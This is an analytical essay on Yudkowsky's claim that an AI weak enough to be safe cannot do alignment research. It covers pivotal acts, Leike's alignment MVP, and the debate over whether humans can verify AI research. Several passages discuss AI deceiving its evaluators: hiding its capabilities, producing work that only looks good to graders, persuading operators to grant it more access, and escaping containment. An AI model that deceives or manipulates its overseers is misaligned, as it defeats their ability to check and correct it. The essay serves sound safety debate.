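# Yudkowsky's argument that weak, safe AI cannot do alignment research for us

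## The pivotal act, and why Yudkowsky says no weak AI could perform one

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Nobody knows how to do this reliably for systems much smarter than people. One popular plan is to build an AI that is good enough to do alignment research but too weak to be dangerous, and have it work out how to align its stronger successors. Jan Leike and the superalignment team he co-led at OpenAI adopted a version of this plan. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, has argued that AI can do a good deal of this research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the plan cannot work because no AI is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to prevent a catastrophe.

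Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In June 2022 he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work, to kill everyone. His pessimism has hardly changed since then, as Kraus observed in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of the book Yudkowsky later wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. His argument against relying on weak, safe AI is mostly in items 3 to 9 of the list.

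### What counts as success

Yudkowsky calls alignment "lethally difficult" even by a standard far short of perfection. In the later edition of the list published by MIRI, he writes that he would accept an AGI that carries out one enormous engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. If anyone survives, he counts the problem as solved. He also thinks it is solvable in principle. He guesses that people could build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that turn out to work.

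Yudkowsky worries that nobody can write the textbook by the usual trial and error. He calls the decisive moment the first critical try, meaning the first time an AI runs at a level of capability where misalignment would be fatal and nobody could correct it. Developers can study weaker systems beforehand, but he expects some problems to appear only above that level. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees that the critical try has to succeed, but complains that Yudkowsky often goes on to make the much stronger claim that earlier experiments and failures teach nothing. Kraus questions the threshold itself, since Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs that could kill everyone.

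### From rival labs to the pivotal act

Suppose a careful lab builds only a passively safe system, meaning one too weak to do great harm whatever its goals. Yudkowsky objects that other labs could still build a dangerous one. The chips that train AI, called GPUs, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so building a dangerous AI takes fewer and fewer resources. He reckons that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The intervals are guesses, and elsewhere in the same few items he uses six months, a year and three years. His argument depends only on the others gaining that ability before anyone has made the world safe against them.

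The careful lab's weak system does nothing to stop the other labs. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is passively safe too, but owning one does not stop Facebook AI Research from ending the world six months later. Facebook AI Research is his stock example of a lab whose leaders scorned talk of AGI safety. When people suggest using AI only for some harmless-sounding task, he usually answers either that the task takes thinking too powerful to be passively safe or that doing it leaves the other labs free to carry on.

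So somebody, he concludes, must use an AGI for a pivotal act, an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His standard example is "burn all GPUs", with nanomachines hunting down the chips wherever they are. He does not recommend this. He offers it as a mild overestimate of the power that a real pivotal act would take, and says he picked it partly because every pivotal act he knows of lies outside what people will discuss in polite politics. The example also works as a test for alignment proposals. Take any scheme for making an AI safe and ask whether it would align a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs. Many schemes, he says, turn out to apply only to systems that could not do anything of the kind. (In the MIRI edition Yudkowsky writes "pivotal use" where the 2022 text had "pivotal act"; the argument is the same.)

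### The missing weak act

A pivotal weak act would let a careful lab stop other AGIs from destroying the world without using a dangerous AI itself. In item 7 Yudkowsky sets three conditions for such an act. The AI that performs it must be passively safe. The act must be strong enough that no other AGI can destroy the world a year or so later. And people must be unable to do it already, since otherwise there would be no reason to wait for AI. He holds that no such act exists.

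Yudkowsky's own example of a failure is a proposal to deploy GPT-4, then unreleased, on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments. GPT-4 is weak enough to be passively safe in the relevant sense, and the proposal arguably needs AI because people could not write that many patient arguments by hand. But the proposal is too weak, because a better-informed public would not reliably lead every lab on Earth to stop. Burning all GPUs would be strong enough but far from safe. An international treaty might be both safe and strong enough, but it cannot be a pivotal *weak* act either, because diplomats do not need an AGI to sign one.

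Yudkowsky thinks no act meets all three conditions, partly because people have looked for one and found none. That is only suggestive, since few people were looking. His more general reason is that the labs a pivotal act must stop do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them. If people cannot stop the labs unaided, they need a system that can work out things they were far from working out themselves, and he thinks such a system is dangerous.

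The last step needs support, because plenty of software outperforms people at one task without being dangerous. Yudkowsky argues in item 8 that the methods training finds most easily also work on problems nobody wanted the AI to solve, much as any way of driving a red car also works for a blue one. In a late 2021 debate with him, Richard Ngo, a researcher working on AI governance, suggested that a program like AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, does only a small part of the work of inventing nanotechnology because it cannot form new abstract concepts. Yudkowsky agreed, and joked that this was why DeepMind had not taken over the world the year before. He thinks an AI that could invent and use such concepts would also notice that the world contains humans. In item 9 he therefore compares an AGI that is performing a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which stays safe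 only while its designers' safeguards hold.

### Whether the world needs a single act

Christiano rejects the concept of a pivotal act as well as Yudkowsky's conclusion. He argues that aligned AI systems can shorten the dangerous period through several contributions at once, none of which has to be pivotal: advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is a risk, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. By free energy he means something like easy opportunities that nobody has yet taken.

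In an invented example, the world faces a 20% chance of catastrophe in each of ten years, so it gets through all ten with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. If various modest improvements together halve both the yearly risk and the number of dangerous years, the probability rises to 0.9^5, or about 59%, though no single improvement accounts for the increase. If danger works like this, whether a weak AI can perform a pivotal act is the wrong test, and the GPT-4 proposal might deserve a little credit.

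Yudkowsky answers in item 4 that the number of actors able to destroy the world keeps growing, so the yearly risk climbs toward certainty until something stops all of them. Making one lab safer gains only a few months. He also defines a pivotal act narrowly on purpose, because almost any decent project can claim some tiny effect on the fate of the world, and a looser definition would let researchers count whatever they already wanted to do. That is a fair warning about how people choose research topics, but it doesn't show that many partial measures couldn't add up. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about this because their forecasts differ. Christiano expects that by the time any AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems will already have either transformed human research or killed people in more ordinary ways. Yudkowsky expects a much more abrupt change, with little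 useful help before it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, works with a picture closer to Christiano's, in which safety depends on progress in safety methods and on the ability to measure risk and hold back capabilities when necessary.

Christiano also objects that many of the pivotal acts under discussion have a private lab acquire overwhelming hard power and then use it for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers. The same power would let the lab dictate a new world order, and governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates both how hard a covert takeover would be and how forcefully states would respond. He says ordinary political influence is also a long shot, but he gives it better odds than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving.

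Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, made a related argument in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), two months before "AGI Ruin" appeared. He agrees that unaligned AGI could cause extinction, and that if the first safe project leaves the others running, one of them will probably build it. But he denies that the first project must therefore attack its rivals' hardware. He argues that a company will probably develop other startling capabilities before it reaches AGI, and that it can use them to convince influential outsiders who doubted such capabilities and who can then help with regulation. Critch also thinks that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act does damage. A lab that plans to disable its competitors has to hire people who tolerate that stance, and its competitors race harder because they fear for their property and even their safety. He is content for humanity to have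 some means of shutting down runaway AI hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI developers are not the ones planning it. One commenter replied that people who talk about pivotal acts are imagining a world where most institutions do not care, and that "this is the UN's job" doesn't help someone who cannot persuade the UN.

After "AGI Ruin" came out, Critch returned to the subject in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He quotes item 7 and agrees that no pivotal weak act exists. He concludes that no single actor should attempt the whole job. Several states and companies could each do part of it. He sketches an "AI immune system" that would combine much better internet security with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any machines that appear to be running rogue AI.

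Replying to Critch in the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had used "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are frightening, and that a vaguer plan only sounds gentler. He is right about the example, which would need enormous surveillance whoever built it. But dividing the work among states would change how rival labs and armies react, which was Critch's main point. Neither of Critch's posts names a pivotal act that a safe, weak AI could perform, so they don't refute item 7. Christiano's first objection does challenge it.

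### The call for a halt

Item 4 opens with the claim that the world can't just decide not to build AGI. Nine months later, Yudkowsky nevertheless called in TIME for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He said that countries inside the agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike.

The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because item 4 contains an exception. Yudkowsky wrote there that restraint by the big actors only delays the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software comes to a severe halt across the whole Earth. Software progress is the harder of the two to halt. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that algorithms had become 44 times more efficient over seven years. At that pace, the computing power needed for a given result halves about every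 fifteen months, so a fixed limit on training soon becomes much less restrictive. Yudkowsky allowed that great powers controlling all the relevant chips might contain AGI through seven years of such progress, as they have contained nuclear weapons, if AGI came with clearly labeled danger thresholds, which he doubts it will. After a change in methods as large as the arrival of deep learning, they would have to lock down individual GPUs. This is why his TIME proposal lowers its ceiling on computing power over time.

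MIRI has since turned the exception into a draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations; by 2025, about 30 models had already passed ten times that limit. It would move any cluster larger than 16 top-end chips (Nvidia H100s or their equivalent) into monitored facilities. It would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms and chips, which a limit on training runs alone would not cover.

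A halt of this kind would be pivotal, but it doesn't require AGI, so Yudkowsky can support it without accepting that a pivotal weak act exists. His support brings him closer to Christiano on which route is best, though hardly on the odds. In notes added to the TIME article, he called the proposal a last resort and said he did not expect anyone to adopt it. Politics has moved somewhat since then. In September 2026, world leaders at the UN called for reining in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed the calls and asked for practical solutions to follow.

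### Why alignment research is the obvious candidate

One purpose of the halt in MIRI's draft treaty is to give researchers time to work out how to design superhuman minds safely. If an AI could do that research quickly, the careful lab might need neither a treaty nor a swarm of nanomachines. The wiki page *Pivotal act* lists faster-than-human progress on the full alignment problem as an example of a pivotal act.

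The idea meets the conditions in item 7 better than any other proposal. People have not solved alignment themselves, so they have a reason to want AI's help. It is less clear that the idea is strong enough, because a solution on paper would not by itself stop anyone from building a dangerous AGI. The solution would have to be cheap and convincing enough for every lab to adopt, or else let one lab build a powerful AGI that it could trust to stop the others. But the weak AI would not have to do that part.

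Using weak AI for alignment research looks most attractive on safety grounds. An AI research assistant can produce text and code for people to read and test, without using a laboratory or breaking into anything. Yudkowsky generally expected no weak act to be pivotal because rival labs resist being stopped, but solving a research problem doesn't meet that kind of resistance. Critch's worry about frightening competitors mostly disappears too, since few labs would feel threatened by another lab's alignment papers.

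Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that OpenAI's intention to have a future AI do "our AI alignment homework" should make any sensible person panic. He thinks that an AI able to do this research would no longer be passively safe, and that people could not reliably check its work. Christiano, by contrast, expects AI systems to be generating ideas, finding flaws in them and proposing fixes well before they are catastrophically dangerous.

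## Whether an AI good enough to do alignment research is already dangerous

Yudkowsky thinks that limiting an AI to writing research papers, and letting people decide what to do with them, offers little protection. In November 2021 Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, drafted a newsletter summary of the debate between Yudkowsky and Ngo. Shah wrote that Yudkowsky considered it plausible, though unlikely, that narrow AI could do alignment research better than humans. The two then argued about this by email and chat, and Yudkowsky called the idea "just not plausible". He wrote that AI that does better alignment research is dangerous because the work itself requires lethal power, however narrowly the AI goes about it. He said that wanting a system that is weak enough to be safe but can still save the world is nearly always "asking for nonwet water", and he called alignment research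 an extreme case.

Yudkowsky says much the same about an AI that proposes plans and leaves people to carry them out. If a plan is powerful enough to save the world and people don't understand it, it can do as much damage in their hands as in the AI's. If it is too weak to have drastic consequences, the AI is about as useful as a rock. Shah thinks there are useful plans between these extremes, because a written plan can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people executing it don't notice where it leads. Having people carry out the plans doesn't solve alignment, but it raises the level of intelligence at which a misaligned AI becomes deadly. Shah sees a real chance that this level rises far enough for AI to do what is needed before reaching it.

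### What "AI help" could mean

Yudkowsky suspects that optimists never decide what their AI would do, and that they imagine it handing over recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. So he pressed Shah for concrete cases, and said that "AIs helping us with alignment" could mean a complete solution, help with literature review, or new training tricks for reading neural networks.

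The complete solution Yudkowsky has in mind is the textbook from the future. *AGI Ruin* illustrates what it would contain with the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used sigmoid functions, which are fragile and pass training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers eventually replaced them with the ReLU, which just returns the larger of its input and zero. Yudkowsky expects the first attempt at aligning a superintelligence to use the equivalent of sigmoids. He thinks an AI that could supply the better methods in advance would be powerful enough to be pivotal, and that it would kill us.

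Yudkowsky thinks AI help with literature review is safe but far too weak. He told Shah that if such help were enough to prevent extinction, people should already be trying to spend at least $50 million on it. If they couldn't spend the money well, he argued, they also couldn't build the dataset needed to train a narrow AI for the job. He often responds to modest proposals for using AGI by suggesting that humans start on the task now. Shah said that spending $50 million on good personal assistants didn't sound crazy, but agreed that this wasn't the main thing to think about.

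The test works well when an AI costs about as much as the people it would replace, but less well when the AI is much cheaper. At an assumed $200,000 per researcher per year, $50 million buys 250 years of work. An AI that did the same work at a hundredth of the price would supply 25,000 years. Nobody can try that with humans first, because there aren't enough alignment researchers to hire. More literature review probably wouldn't save anyone, however cheap it was, but the same arithmetic applies to harder tasks.

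Shah mostly had the training tricks in mind. He thought developers could build AI systems that know a great deal about how activity inside a neural network corresponds to human concepts, without making those systems very general or very good at planning. Yudkowsky didn't call this impossible or even especially dangerous. He had similar ideas, and guessed that if someone tested 60 of them, about three would work. But he thought better tools for reading networks would mostly provide stronger evidence that an AI was planning to kill us, without any way to stop it. Shah replied that some of his proposals would change the system, for example by adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave better on them. He concluded that their real disagreement was about how hard it is to align large neural networks at all.

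This exchange shows that "nonwet water" is a narrower claim than it first appears. Yudkowsky accepts that weak AI could produce some useful alignment research, but denies that it could produce enough. Much of the dispute is therefore about AI whose abilities fall between searching the literature and writing a textbook from the future, such as AI that might do the work of a good human researcher, perhaps thousands of times over.

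In *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, chapter 11 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares again consider whether people can just direct AI to solve the alignment problem. The chapter also covers research into reading AI minds and the readiness of AI companies. If alignment is still at the stage of alchemy, as the title suggests, a lab has no mature science for making its AI researcher trustworthy.

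### Why research might take dangerous reasoning

Yudkowsky is pessimistic because he thinks good research requires consequentialist reasoning. This is a kind of planning, unrelated to the ethical theory called consequentialism. The planner considers possible actions, predicts what each would lead to, scores the results by how well they meet a goal, and picks an action that scores well.

The procedure for designing an experiment can also serve harmful goals. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is honest or merely behaves well when it expects a test. She thinks of several experiments, predicts what each would show under either explanation, and runs one where the predictions differ. An AI could use the same procedure of listing options and predicting their results to choose a message that would persuade its operators to give it more access.

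In the debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that science is riskier to automate than mathematics, partly because an AI scientist must model the real world to form hypotheses about it. People also have to judge the results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. He thought alignment research was worse still, because it seems to require writing AI code and modeling human psychology in great detail. He would rather risk building an AI that designs nanomachines, which he considered lethally dangerous but less so than one that does alignment research.

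Ngo thought that goal-directedness comes in degrees and depends on training. Evolution shaped humans to survive and compete for power, but hardly at all to do science. Training an AI mainly on scientific questions might therefore produce a brilliant scientist with little interest in power. He imagined an AI that excels at experiments lasting hours or days but loses track of what it is doing over a month, because nobody trained it to remember for that long.

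Yudkowsky conceded that an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on fields like mathematics, probably wouldn't destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He also doubted that training an AI on short tasks would keep its attention span short. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo also warned that people who don't know how human abilities work will tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who didn't know the brain has separate areas for sight and hearing would expect any mind with one sense to have the other. Still, he thought people in this debate usually make the opposite mistake and imagine abilities to be more separable than they are.

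Yudkowsky found it very hard to explain why. He said that seeing consequentialism in all the places where it occurs probably takes homework exercises, and that he hadn't worked out which ones to set. In a comment on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Ngo later took this difficulty as evidence against him, arguing that if Yudkowsky understood the ideas well enough to justify his confidence, he wouldn't have found them so hard to explain. That inference is a bit hasty, since people can know things they explain badly. But without a better explanation, everyone else has little reason to share his confidence.

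### Leike's minimal researcher

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) answers the objection by proposing a "minimal viable product" for alignment, or alignment MVP, rather than a complete solution. This is an AI just capable and aligned enough to make more alignment progress than humans can. Its most urgent job would be to make its successor better aligned than itself.

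An AI that does alignment research could be much more limited than one that acts in the world like a chief executive. It would need to exceed humans in only a few fields and could be worse than them in most others. People would set its goals, which wouldn't need to stretch over long periods. It wouldn't need lasting memory either, because its developers could train it on the necessary background and supply the rest with each task. They could also keep it off the internet and stop it from running arbitrary code. Leike admits that these precautions wouldn't contain a very smart system that wanted to escape, but he expects them to widen the safety margin for a while.

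Leike attributes the objection about consequentialist reasoning to MIRI and researchers close to it. He says they also think an AI without such reasoning would miss important ways in which smarter systems seek power. He replies that working out the thoughts of a much smarter system is "pretty hopeless" for anyone, but that researchers can instead study the incentives its training creates. He adds that a system may learn a goal different from the one its training rewards, and that researchers have to deal with this separately. He thinks a much weaker system can clearly help with his own kind of alignment research, and that fairly ordinary AI is enough to prove this.

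Leike's example of a safe and useful system is a theorem prover. Given a formal mathematical statement, it returns a proof or a counterexample, and a separate program checks the answer. The checker rejects false proofs, so nobody has to trust the prover. He thinks it would speed up any alignment research based on formal mathematics and help people find security holes in software.

The essay also raises a stronger objection to the narrow design. Most of what alignment researchers do is ordinary machine learning, such as writing code, training models and looking at plots. An AI that can do this can also make AI more capable, so rapid AI-driven progress may have begun by the time it exists. Leike answers that somebody will automate machine learning research anyway, and that automation would let labs move computing power from capabilities to alignment whenever their alignment methods fell short.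 Labs could do that, but competition gives them a reason not to. Leike also comes close to granting Yudkowsky's point that this work requires AI that can write AI.

### How much help comes before the danger

Christiano's case depends on the order in which AI gains abilities. He thinks Yudkowsky expects AI to improve itself extremely fast before it can make superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says that AI will more likely improve AI by doing research much as humans do, and will get better at it gradually (disagreement 4). He adds that AI will be able to help with research in small ways well before it can double the pace of AI progress, and that by the time it can double that pace, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly (disagreement 7). He grants that this doesn't make the problem go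 away, because if humans can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AI would.

In point 22, Christiano went further, writing that because AI is fast and cheap, it would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it needed superhuman understanding of most of the world. A commenter objected that making humans obsolete was a very high bar, and Christiano agreed that his claim was incorrect. He now thought that AI systems that remained worse than humans in many ways probably wouldn't replace human alignment researchers, though they might contribute more than the humans did. The retraction counts against any plan to hand over all alignment research while AI is still weak, but it has little effect on a plan in which people and AI work together for a few years.

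Point 25 of Christiano's list is relevant to whether such an AI would manipulate the people it worked with. He sees no reason why AI must become superhuman at persuasion before it becomes superhuman at research, since labs that want AI to do research will train it for research and build tools for that work. He also very weakly expects AI to have a relative advantage in research because humans are so poorly adapted to it. Ngo made a similar point about evolution.

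Yudkowsky's "lethal" systems and Leike's limited ones would be easier to tell apart if planning arrived all at once. Shah agrees with Yudkowsky that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning and that people will end up building AI that makes such plans. But he expects the shallow rules of thumb in today's AI to gradually deepen until they amount to planning, and he thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change. If Shah is right, there may be a long period in which AI plans well enough to help with research but can still be contained. Gradual progress could still be fast. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AI that could destroy the world if someone turned it up.

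### An AI that imitates a researcher

Soares and Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed attempt to settle the question. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky (2023) reports that they agreed a dangerous AI is one that is powerful enough to disempower humans, pursues goals that serve almost any purpose, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, and does not reliably avoid plainly unintended harm, such as releasing a bioweapon. They also agreed that useful help means new insights that challenge existing approaches, so a coding assistant wouldn't count.

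Karnofsky proposed an unrealistic training method that he considered fairly safe. Developers scale up GPT-3 about a thousandfold and train it to predict text until it has the raw ability to replace a top alignment researcher. They then make it act exactly like one particular researcher, Alice, using only about ten rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behavior. Both men agreed that a perfect copy of Alice would be safe. Karnofsky reasoned that if even this method had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, more realistic methods might also succeed by luck. If the chance was 10% or less, the world would need much better techniques.

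Soares thought that even this method would probably fail. Early in training, the model can predict Alice from shallow patterns, such as her habit of examining one part of a network after another. Later, to predict what she decides to do after finishing a plan, it has to learn habits such as removing obstacles, keeping options open and reconsidering what she is really trying to achieve. Without these habits the model wanders aimlessly, perhaps examining the same part again, but once it has them it may reconsider its own goals and remove obstacles to whatever it ends up wanting.

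Soares argued that the AI would learn Alice's decency less thoroughly, because her ordinary behavior doesn't reveal what she ultimately wants. Alice doesn't murder strangers for research money, but neither would someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, since murder would be a stupid way to do it. Once the AI leaves familiar territory, it corrects its mistakes in pursuing power because it notices when it isn't gaining any, but nothing comparable corrects its mistakes about decency. Soares was about 85% confident in his overall view.

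Karnofsky changed his mind somewhat but still thought this outcome much less likely than Soares did, at least for some training methods. Soares's argument is the best account of why imitating a good person might not produce one. Its weakest step is the claim that decency is much harder to learn than ambition, since human writing is full of people explaining why they refuse to do profitable but terrible things. How far that lesson carries over to situations no human has faced is an empirical question that the thought experiment can't answer.

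### Theorem provers in practice

Within two years of Leike's essay, Google DeepMind had built AlphaProof, a system close to his theorem prover. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. People first translated the problems into the formal language of Lean, a proof checker. AlphaProof then searched for proofs and Lean checked them, so nobody had to trust AlphaProof.

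Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this in 2021. He told Ngo that if a machine-readable proof of a single theorem slightly beyond human reach would save the world, one plausible way to get it would be to build a shallow system that memorized huge numbers of proof patterns and searched through them. In that case, he said, he would immediately make this his main line of research. A powerful theorem prover therefore doesn't refute his argument. He and Leike disagree about how much of alignment anyone can turn into theorems.

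The results of the 2025 Olympiad count against the hope for narrow tools. That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general language model had solved five of the six problems, writing its proofs in ordinary language for people to grade. This is closer to Yudkowsky's picture, in which training on a task produces abilities that extend well beyond it. Leike had expected to start from a general language model and suggested removing some of its abilities with "targeted brain damage". But a general model lacks the safety of a system that knows only mathematics. Still, these models did difficult mathematics without being able to overpower anyone. That fits Christiano's expectation that useful abilities arrive before catastrophic ones, though contest problems, unlike open research problems, have known answers.

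Yudkowsky's claim is about AI strong enough to solve alignment. He and Christiano both expect people to survive weaker systems, so survival so far is hardly evidence for either view. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky's predictions tend to be testable only at some later point, which makes his record impossible to assess. The two views do differ about what should happen before then. If Christiano and Leike are right, AI should speed up alignment research substantially while people can still correct its mistakes.

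## Whether people can check alignment research done by an AI

People can correct an AI's mistakes only if they notice them. In items 28 to 31 of the MIRI edition of his list, Yudkowsky argues that they won't, at least in any work powerful enough to matter. An AI that is smarter than its operators in some field considers options they would never think of, so they can't go through the possibilities themselves (item 28). Nobody fully understands the world its outputs affect, either, so people can't tell from reading an output whether the consequences will be good (item 29).

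Item 30 applies this to pivotal acts. The AI would rely on knowledge that people lack, so they couldn't work out everything else its actions would do. Yudkowsky concludes that no AI output can both save the world and be simple enough for people to check first. He considers such an output another pivotal weak act. Further down the list, he imagines showing an air conditioner's design to someone from the thirteenth century, who still wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold.

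These difficulties would arise even with an honest AI, because it can be wrong in ways its readers miss. Item 31 adds the problem of deliberate deception, since an AI that understands its situation can choose what people see, including how intelligent it appears. An AI can also learn to produce work that only looks good, without any plan to mislead, because its training rewards whatever impresses the graders.

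In April 2023 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how he expects relying on an AI for alignment research to go wrong. The AI proposes a scheme for aligning a superintelligence and predicts how weaker systems will behave. Its predictions all come true while the systems are passively safe. Then developers build a system whose safety depends on the scheme, and everyone dies. Yudkowsky said that effective altruists, whose movement funds much of AI safety, had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano. Since people couldn't tell which of two humans was right, even though he believes both are honest, he didn't see how they would do better with an alien AI that might be lying.

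### Leike's case that checking is easier

Leike's plan for an alignment MVP relies on evaluation being easier than generation. If that holds for alignment, people can leave most of the research to AI and spend their own time judging it. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* gives several examples. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, which implies that for many problems checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well. Shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers can judge their staff's work in a fraction of the time it takes to do.

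Leike's evidence from research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which once had two committees independently review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write but only 12 hours to review, with four reviews of three hours each. The committees nevertheless agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

That agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because NeurIPS rejects most papers and two committees would often agree by chance. If each accepted a random 25%, both would accept 6.25% of the papers and both would reject 56.25%, so they would agree 62.5% of the time. The real committees' agreement rate was about 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. At the same acceptance rate, each committee would reject about 46% of the papers that the other accepted. The reviews provide useful information for 12 hours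 of work, but they are a poor filter if accepting one bad paper could be fatal. Two committees can also agree because they share a mistake. Leike himself says the figures don't show whether NeurIPS papers advance knowledge, and that his examples don't prove the principle for alignment research.

He also lists exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but it is very hard to tell whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Work designed to fool a reviewer may also be much harder to judge than ordinary work. And if reviewers suspect that a program contains a trojan, they can't run it to see what happens, so rewriting it from scratch might be better than hunting for the flaw.

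Christiano is more confident than Leike that people can check this research. In disagreement 19 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls Yudkowsky's claim about checking probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues that in practical research and development, verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain. But in most of those domains, people verify a thing partly by using it. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they won't have to solve it until it is too late. He therefore expects some of the biggest questions to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning, which is harder to check than a prototype.

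Leike also argues that if people can't recognize good alignment research, then a human who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else either, and every AGI developer would have to solve it again. That should worry anyone who wants to leave alignment research to humans, but it won't persuade Yudkowsky, who already believes it. He ends his list by complaining that the field cannot recognize real progress and that another billion dollars would buy mostly noise.

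### A hundred missing bits

Earlier in 2022, Leike had posted a link to his essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* on the forum LessWrong. A commenter objected that choosing proposals that look good to a reviewer also favors proposals that fool the reviewer. Another illustrated the problem with invented numbers, imagining an AI that writes proposals as strings of 10,000 bits. Of the 2^10,000 possible strings, perhaps 2^1,000 are coherent English, 2^200 of those are alignment proposals that look promising to a human, and 2^100 of the promising ones would work.

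Someone who picks a promising proposal at random then has a 2^100/2^200 = 2^−100 chance of getting one that works, or about one in 10^30. Each bit of selection halves the number of candidates, so narrowing the promising proposals to the ones that work takes another 100 bits. Selecting again for proposals that look promising can't provide those bits, because all the remaining candidates already look promising.

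A third participant asked whether so many bad proposals would survive if a top researcher such as Christiano studied one for a week. A reply gave guesses for how the number might shrink with longer scrutiny. The last two columns below use those guesses and assume that every correct proposal survives.

| Scrutiny | Proposals that still look good | Missing bits | Chance that a random survivor works |
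|---|---|---|---|
| Rating during training | 2^300 | 200 | about 1 in 10^60 |
| Christiano thinks for a day | 2^250 | 150 | about 1 in 10^45 |
| Christiano thinks for a month | 2^200 | 100 | about 1 in 10^30 |
| Christiano thinks for five years | 2^150 | 50 | about 1 in 10^15 |

Five years of Christiano's time removes 150 of the 200 missing bits, which would still leave hopeless odds if researchers picked ideas at random. They do not pick at random, and the commenter who proposed the example thought that truth-seeking humans reach only a tiny part of the space of persuasive ideas, most of it correct. On this view, an AI that worked as they do would be aligned enough. Its way of doing research would supply the missing bits, and the commenter found it plausible that developers could get them somehow.

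One participant in the thread replied that the same count applies to people. Most of the possible documents that look like good alignment work are bad, whether a human or an AI writes them, and however smart the author is. The participant recommended thinking instead about delegating the work to sociopathic humans, who would cheat whenever cheating was easier. If the evaluation is short, fooling the reviewer is obviously easier. If it is long and well-informed critics look for holes, the participant expected that doing good work would rapidly become easier. Others objected that human authors know how they arrived at a proposal, that their errors are mostly honest, and that reviewers depend on that honesty more than they realize.

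The count does show that approval alone won't make an AI truthful. But we can't infer much from it about how often an AI would write a correct proposal, because that depends on the AI's training, which the example leaves out.

### What AI reviewers could add

In the same thread, a skeptic who doubted that checking is easy argued that people are too readily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and cited the history of philosophy and cryptography. Someone replied that recognizing a good cipher is still easier than inventing one, and recognizing an attack is easier than coming up with it. The skeptic answered that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, may have taken only a tenth as much effort as learning what attacks a good cipher has to withstand, and that still nobody could prove it secure. On this account, most of the effort goes into learning how to evaluate a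 cipher. The skeptic also thought that cryptography is easier than alignment and that philosophy might be the better comparison.

Leike joined in and distinguished two claims. The strong one is that unaided humans can tell good alignment proposals from bad, or at least never accept a bad one. Missing good proposals matters much less, since an AI can always write more. If ten of an AI's 1,000 proposals are good, accepting only one of those ten is enough, but accepting all ten along with five bad ones may cause a disaster. Leike thought the strong claim was probably false. If it were true, ordinary training on human feedback should be enough to align an alignment MVP.

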